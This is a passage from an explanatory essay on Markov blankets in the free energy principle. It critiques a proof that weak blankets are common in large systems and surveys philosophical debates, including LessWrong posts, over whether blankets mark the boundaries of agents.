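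Sakthivadivel nearly acknowledges the problem in the closing section, saying that the proof is so elegant only because it establishes "relative blankted-ness" [sic], meaning that such systems are comparatively weakly blanketed for their size. Sakthivadivel then says that this suffices to prove the sparse coupling conjecture. It does not, because the conjecture is that H<sub>ημ</sub> is zero, and a relative index can go to zero while H<sub>ημ</sub> stays the same or grows.

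The preprint also suggests that one could drop the assumption of a zero average, since large departures from a small average would still be very unlikely. This is right for the relative measure, but dropping the assumption makes the problem worse on the absolute measure, because a small average adds up over many variables. If the products average 0.01h, the raw index is about h with 100 variables and about 100h with 10,000, before any random variation.

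### The non-linear case

Everything so far assumes that Q and Γ are constant. Friston's conjecture is about non-linear systems, so the extension to them bears on it most directly. Let Φ be the total of the extra terms that appear when Q and Γ vary from state to state. For H<sub>ημ</sub> to be zero, the sum of products must equal Φ, instead of zero, at every state. Dividing both sides by h(n − 1) gives X = Φ′.

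The theorem for this case does not work as printed. It sets out to bound

$$P\big(\Phi' + \varepsilon < |X| < \Phi' - \varepsilon\big),$$

but for any positive ε this event is impossible. With Φ′ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, for instance, |X| would have to be above 0.4 and below 0.2. The probability is zero whatever the system is like. Sakthivadivel presumably meant the chance that |X| differs from Φ′ by more than ε.

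The conditions on Φ also contradict each other. The statement of the theorem requires Φ to lie between n − 1 + ε and h, which means that Φ′ is at most 1/(n − 1), but the last step of the proof requires Φ′ to be at least n − 1 + ε. With 100 variables, Φ′ would have to be both below about 0.01 and above 99. The second condition would also rule out any blanket, since X never exceeds 1 and so could not equal Φ′. The proof seems to need this condition because the printed exponent is −(Φ′ ± ε)²/2(n − 1). For a fixed Φ′, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the bound gets worse unless Φ′ grows too.

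A more modest version of the theorem holds. If Φ′ is at most 1/(n − 1), then in a large system Φ′ and X are both close to zero, so the gap between them is small. That gives a weak blanket in the relative sense at any one state. But the theorem's condition makes h at least n − 1, which makes the relative measure even more lenient than before. With 100 variables, a normalised gap of 0.1 allows a raw gap of about 980. The proof also does not cover all states at once. It adds up the risk over pairs of variables, although the preprint says the non-linear condition is stricter because it must hold everywhere. The printed argument therefore does not support the preprint's conclusion that the extra terms "allow for the same tail estimates, even when they are large".

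### How later work describes the result

The preprint's public record shows no journal version and no revision after August 2022, and no critique of the proof appears to have been published. Later papers have mostly cited the result as established. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead and colleagues state it more strongly, writing that "the probability of the blanket index vanishing tends to one with dimension". This sentence omits the division by h(n − 1) and the assumptions about randomness.

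Without them the statement is wrong even in a very simple model. Sakthivadivel has illustrated the idea elsewhere with matrices whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely. If the entries are independent, the chance that a given pair has an index of exactly zero, and so is strictly independent, falls from about 6 per cent with 100 variables to about 0.6 per cent with 10,000. The accompanying counting argument shows only that the index almost never reaches its largest possible value, which is a much weaker result than showing that the index is small.

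Ramstead and colleagues are more careful in a footnote to the same paper, where they say that a large enough system is bound to have a "(weak)" blanket, and that in some of the more interesting cases the boundary states are not strictly Markov blankets. Sakthivadivel has also called weak blankets "almost tautological", which fits the theorem better than the main text does. But a property that nearly everything has by definition is little help in distinguishing a thing from its surroundings.

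One of the co-authors has since described the steady-state case differently. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, cite the preprint for conditions that guarantee blankets at steady state. They also say that systems with sparse coupling "do not generally result in steady state distributions that also have blanket structure", and that such blankets are rarely realised. Their own method uses paths. If the noise is independent, the blanket's whole history, once known, acts as a fixed driving force on the inside and the outside, which are then independent of each other. This holds in systems of any size, including Biehl's, and needs no theorem about large numbers. The drawback is that the blanket is now an entire history rather than a present condition.

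Pearson tested for approximate blankets in a large simulated system. The model tracks two chemicals on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, about two million variables, and produces spots that consume one of the chemicals, grow, divide and die. Pearson compared the average concentration in a spot's core with the average in a ring just outside it, across 96,315 observations. Without conditioning, the two averages shared 0.075 nats of information. Conditioning on the concentrations at the spot's boundary lowered this by only about a fifth, to 0.061.

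Conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised it to 0.130. Flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so it behaves like the wet lawn in the sprinkler example. Pearson says such boundaries do not count as approximate blankets in Sakthivadivel's sense.

A thicker boundary screened the core much better. Conditioning on the flow and a band of the surrounding field about one spot radius wide left at most 0.005 nats of mutual information between the core and what lay beyond the band. This approximate screening supports the view that local interactions produce blankets of a certain thickness. (It is not a direct test of the theorem, because Pearson's equations contain no noise and the test uses averages at a single instant.) But when Pearson repeated the measurement on disks of the same size in the gaps between spots, a band only two-thirds as thick screened them.

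## Whether a Markov blanket marks the boundary of an agent

Pearson's disks of empty background show that a statistical boundary can surround nothing in particular. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object more generally to treating such boundaries as the edges of organisms, minds or agents. They argue that a blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that mathematics alone cannot turn it into a boundary in the world. They do not dispute that Markov blankets exist or are useful.

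"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" uses "Pearl blanket" for a Markov blanket that is a tool for analysing a model, and "Friston blanket" for one that is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the one between a cell and the fluid around it.

### How a modelling tool became a boundary

A Pearl blanket depends on the modeller's choices. Bruineberg and colleagues draw a network of 20 variables in which x<sub>10</sub> and x<sub>9</sub> have different blankets, so a modeller must decide what is inside the blanket before finding it. The choice of which variables to model also depends on the available data. A brain scanner that records one value for a whole block of tissue cannot support a model with a node for each neuron. Modellers also prefer the simplest network that accounts for their data, which may leave out much of the brain.

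Bruineberg and colleagues trace the change of meaning to a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper. Friston let particles move through a viscous fluid under short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces, and kept a third of them from affecting the others electrochemically. At the end of the run, he drew a network with an arrow wherever one particle affected another electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected nodes as the internal states and used Pearl's rule of parents, children and co-parents to find their blanket. On a plot of the particles, the blanket forms a ring around the internal ones, rather like a cell membrane.

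Much of this result comes from decisions Friston made in advance. He left the Newtonian forces out of the network and chose eight internal states, though nothing in the simulation requires that number. Since the forces are short-range, particles that are close in the network are also close in space, so one would expect a ring. The last step treats a property of the network as a property of the soup. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a reification fallacy, meaning that it treats something abstract as concrete.

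### The knee-jerk example

Bruineberg and colleagues use the example of the knee-jerk reflex, which doctors test with a small hammer. The doctor's intention leads to the hammer blow, which activates neurons in the patient's spinal cord. The patient's intention can activate the same neurons through a command from the cortex. These neurons make the leg move, but another person can also move it by kicking it. Bruineberg and colleagues work through the first two choices of "inside" in the table, and the third follows by the same rule.

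| Chosen inside | Markov blanket | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical command | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer | Doctor's intention, leg movement, other person's kick |
| Spinal neurons | Hammer, cortical command, leg movement, other person's kick | Both intentions |
| Patient's intention, cortical command and spinal neurons | Hammer, leg movement, other person's kick | Doctor's intention |

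Every blanket in the table is exact, but in the first row the boundary of the patient's cortical command includes the doctor's hammer, because the hammer is a co-parent that acts on the same neurons. In the second row, the hammer and the patient's own cortex have the same formal role, as "sensory" states of the spinal cord. It would be odd to conclude that the spinal neurons are an agent inferring the doctor's intentions. The third row comes closest to an ordinary idea of the patient, but only because we already knew which variables belonged to the patient. Even there, the blanket includes another person's kick.

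A more detailed model doesn't settle where the boundary lies. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal along a nerve. Once the network includes those steps, the hammer is no longer next to the spinal neurons and drops out of their blanket. Each added step moves the boundary further inwards, with no obvious place to stop before the chemicals at the nearest synapse.

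Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that supporters of the free energy principle face a dilemma. They can treat blankets as modelling tools, which is harmless but reveals little about where agents end. Or they can add assumptions about what an agent is, but then those assumptions, rather than the blankets, determine the boundary. The example supports this conclusion well, but it leaves open the weaker claim that every agent's boundary is a Markov blanket, even though most blankets are not agent boundaries.

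### Instrumentalist and realist replies

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 35 commentaries, which Bruineberg and colleagues answered in *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022). In one commentary, *The empire strikes back* (2021), Ramstead argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in two settings, static inference and random dynamics. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same whether we treat it as a whole number or a real number, even though only the real numbers include others between 1 and 2.

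This is a fair point about the definition. But all the blankets in the knee-jerk example are ordinary Pearl blankets. The problem arises only when someone calls one side of a blanket an agent, and the comparison with numbers doesn't help with that step.

Ramstead's other reply is that the free energy principle is physics, not metaphysics, and is compatible with instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions. Scientists can then use blankets to build models of organisms' boundaries and test those models against data. This accepts the first side of the dilemma. It is also more modest than a 2019 paper that Ramstead co-wrote, which stated: "The claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological." Ramstead says that Bruineberg and colleagues misunderstood this, and that the "ontology" consisted of scientific models of boundaries all along. (Sakthivadivel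 is not an author of the reply, but Ramstead thanks Sakthivadivel for discussions of it.)

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but think it is a matter of degree. A scientist can start by using a blanket merely as a tool, then gradually add detail about the mechanism, such as how a cell makes its own membrane. As the model gains detail, the scientist makes more specific claims about the real boundary.

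Seth and colleagues treat the difference between being a model and having one in the same way. An observer can regard a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, as a model of its surroundings. A brain that uses a model to predict its sensory input has one. They suggest that the claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to predictions that nobody would have made otherwise.

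This is probably the most useful reply, because it describes how evidence could favour one boundary over another. It also concedes a good deal, because if facts about membrane production show that a cell ends at its membrane, the blanket only records that answer. Seth and colleagues maintain that the blanket still helps explain the boundary, since it specifies the part of the model that concerns it.

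Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy defended realism in their commentary. They deny that describing an organism's boundary as a Markov blanket is an illicit reification. They appeal to a structural realism drawn from Bayesian cognitive science, on which a successful model can capture the real structure of its target. Hohwy had earlier written that an agent disappears when its blanket breaks down. But even if the independences in the knee-jerk network were all real, we would still have to choose among its blankets.

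### The map and the territory

Sakthivadivel's contribution to this debate is *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, a paper that Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston posted in 2022 and revised in June 2025. It responds to the charge that supporters of the principle confuse the map (a scientific model) with the territory (the system it describes). The paper cites Bruineberg and colleagues as a source of this charge, but does not name them in the text or discuss their examples.

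They reply that the principle gives scientists a map of systems that themselves behave like maps. In the three-variable chain, the scientist's model is the joint distribution of η, b and μ. Within that model, the internal state μ corresponds to an estimate of η, the distribution q<sub>μ</sub>(η). The scientist is therefore modelling an internal state that looks as if it is modelling η, and the mathematics represents the two models with different distributions.

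This shows that the principle does not confuse the scientist's model with the organism's, but Bruineberg and colleagues were mainly worried about confusing the scientist's model with the world. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston later define the "territory" as the joint distribution and the "map" as the internal estimate. Those definitions make the fallacy easy to avoid, but both distributions are part of the scientist's description, so the argument no longer addresses the physical system.

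Their other argument relies on the principle of maximum entropy, a standard method for choosing the least biased distribution that fits what one knows. They argue that the free energy principle is mathematically equivalent to this method, so it gives the best possible model given the modeller's knowledge. But they add that the modeller must still supply the constraints and the form of the model, which does "most of the heavy lifting". This includes choosing the variables, so the method cannot determine whether the hammer belongs in the network. They also say that what modellers call a particle ultimately reflects what modellers can observe and identify as persistent, a claim Bruineberg and colleagues could accept.

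### What a proof that blankets are common could answer

The theorem on weak blankets is relevant to a different criticism. Raja and colleagues (2021) argued that the free energy principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets, and so does not apply to some interesting systems that have none. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepts the logic but rejects the claim that some systems have no blankets, and cites Sakthivadivel's preprint as proof that essentially all large systems have them "in the appropriate sense".

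This is the right kind of reply to Raja and colleagues, though the theorem limits the blanket index only relative to its largest possible value. It does not answer Bruineberg and colleagues, who can accept that blankets are everywhere, and Sakthivadivel does not appear to have used it to answer them. The map-territory paper cites the preprint only to support the idea that a thing can be separated from its surroundings.

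A proof that blankets are common would make it harder to treat them as special. Friston's contrast between a cell and a candle flame depended on the flame having no blanket. Ramstead suggests that weak blankets may help with flames, since they allow material to turn over. Sakthivadivel's timescale argument supports this, because the gas moves quickly while the shape of the flame changes slowly. But if the flame has a blanket too, having one no longer distinguishes it from the cell.

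In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the principle as starting from a "stipulative" definition of a thing, not from a claim about what things really are. This position is consistent, and it means that a blanket cannot separate living things from everything else. The map-territory paper shows how broad the definition is when it says that most things behave like maps at some level of description. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a rock, which has a fairly clear boundary but would not sensibly be called an agent by anyone.

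### Which blanket is the agent's?

Even exact blankets are plentiful. In a chain of 100 variables where each depends directly only on its neighbours, any unbroken run of variables can serve as the inside. Its blanket is the variable just beyond each end of the run, or only one variable if the run reaches an end of the chain. There are 5,050 such runs, and all but four leave at least one variable outside both the run and its blanket. The chain therefore has 5,046 equally valid ways to separate an inside from an outside.

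Weak blankets add many more possible boundaries. Sakthivadivel's bound depends on how many variables are inside and outside, but not on which ones they are. There are about 10<sup>4577</sup> ways to divide 10,000 variables into 4,000 inside, 4,000 outside and 2,000 in between. Most would put strongly coupled variables on opposite sides, which the theorem excludes. But where interactions are local, one can still choose half a cell, or two cells and the fluid between them, and treat a thick enough layer around the chosen region as the blanket.

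In a reply to Raja and colleagues, Ramstead suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". On this reading, when a brain tracks the state of the heart, the heart counts as external even though it is inside the body. This fits the mathematics well, but it means the labels do not mark where the organism ends.

A blanket also doesn't indicate which side is the agent, because its definition stays the same if we swap η and μ. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston accept this symmetry and conclude that the environment is also an agent that models the particle. That may be a useful way to think about coupled systems, but it is far from the everyday idea of an agent.

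One could reply that there is no reason to expect a single boundary. Biologists study organelles, cells and whole animals without asking which of them is the real unit. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in a chapter of *Philosophy and Predictive Processing* (2017) that the Markov property in living agents picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". Clark welcomes this because it fits the idea that a mind can extend into the body and its tools.

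Hohwy, however, had used Markov blankets to argue that the mind is sealed off behind the senses. Two philosophers had drawn opposite conclusions from the same formalism, which suggests that their conclusions depended on something else. Menary and Gillett (2022) take this point further than Bruineberg and colleagues do. In *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, they argue that neither Pearl nor Friston blankets are enough to settle the debate about extended minds.

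### Memory and whole histories

Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl objected in another of the commentaries that some obvious candidates for agents may not have a blanket even at a single moment. An agent that interacts with the world only through its sensors and motors need not be independent of the world given the present state of those sensors and motors.

Memory is enough to cause the problem, because an internal state that stores an earlier reading can carry information about the outside that the present boundary lacks. Suppose the outside temperature η has mean 0 and variance 1, and stays fixed while a sensor takes two readings, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>. Each reading equals η plus independent noise of variance 1, and the internal state stores their sum, μ = s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>. For someone who knows only the present reading, s<sub>2</sub>, the variance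 of η is ½. If they also learn μ, they can work out s<sub>1</sub>, and the variance falls to ⅓.

Once we know both readings, μ adds no information. The sensor's history is a blanket even though its present state is not, and this is the reason for defining blankets over whole paths. This definition suits agents because most of them remember things, but it does not reduce the number of blankets. If the noise is independent, any division of a system with no direct coupling between inside and outside has an exact path blanket, even if the division cuts through an organism.

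### Boundaries that move

A further difficulty is that agents move and replace their parts. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, renews its entire membrane in an estimated 4 to 10 minutes. A blanket made of particular molecules would soon scatter, and the agent would move away from a blanket made of particular places.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have also discussed this problem. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch defines the boundary of an organism as an approximate, directed Markov blanket, and hopes to apply the definition to AI safety. Abram Demski responded on 20 November 2023 with *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, a LessWrong post that sets out an argument by Sam Eisenstat.

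Suppose each variable in a model describes what is at one place at one time. A beetle walks to the left if a light comes on and to the right if it doesn't. A set of variables that covers only the left-hand path misses the beetle whenever the light stays off, while a set that covers both paths always includes places where the beetle is not. Since a blanket is a fixed set of variables, no blanket can contain all of the beetle and nothing else. The modeller could instead give the beetle a variable that follows it wherever it goes, but would then have already identified the agent and wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

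Demski later marked the post "no longer endorsed", citing a comment by a reader, John, who pointed out that variables need not describe places. The temperature of the beetle's surface is a valid variable, even though working it out from a map of places is complicated. John still thinks that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but agrees that the simple picture does not explain where the agent is.

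Demski still worries that such variables may not fit neatly into a causal model, so it is unclear what would count as the agent's inputs and outputs. This matters for Critch's project, and Demski would like a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, three other alignment researchers disagreed strongly with the original criticism.

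Beck and Ramstead's 2025 algorithm is designed to find boundaries that move. It uses observations of many small components to label each one, at each moment, as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. It also fits rules for how the three groups evolve, in which the inside and the environment affect each other only through the boundary. It alternates between improving the labels and improving the rules. Because the labels can change, the algorithm can represent an object that travels through a fixed medium or exchanges material with its surroundings.

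Beck and Ramstead tried the method on Newton's cradle (a row of hanging steel balls that pass on a collision), a burning fuse, the Lorenz system and a simulated cell. The fuse is a good test of a moving boundary because the flame travels along stationary material. These are small simulations with fairly clear answers, so they show that the method can work, but not that it would find the boundary of an animal in a messy environment.

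The method also partly answers Eisenstat's argument, because the modeller doesn't have to specify where the object is. The modeller still chooses what to observe and what form the rules can take. Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary's path over time, rather than identifying the object by its blanket alone, because the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. Two objects are of the same type if replacing the inside of the first with the inside of the second, along with its connections to the boundary, would not change those statistics.

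The definition depends on the environment, as Beck and Ramstead point out. In a car park where nobody drives, cars with and without engines could be the same type of object, but on a road they would not be. The definition applies to a burning fuse as readily as to a cell. Calling only the cell an agent requires a further criterion, and one candidate is the self-production that Seth and colleagues mention.
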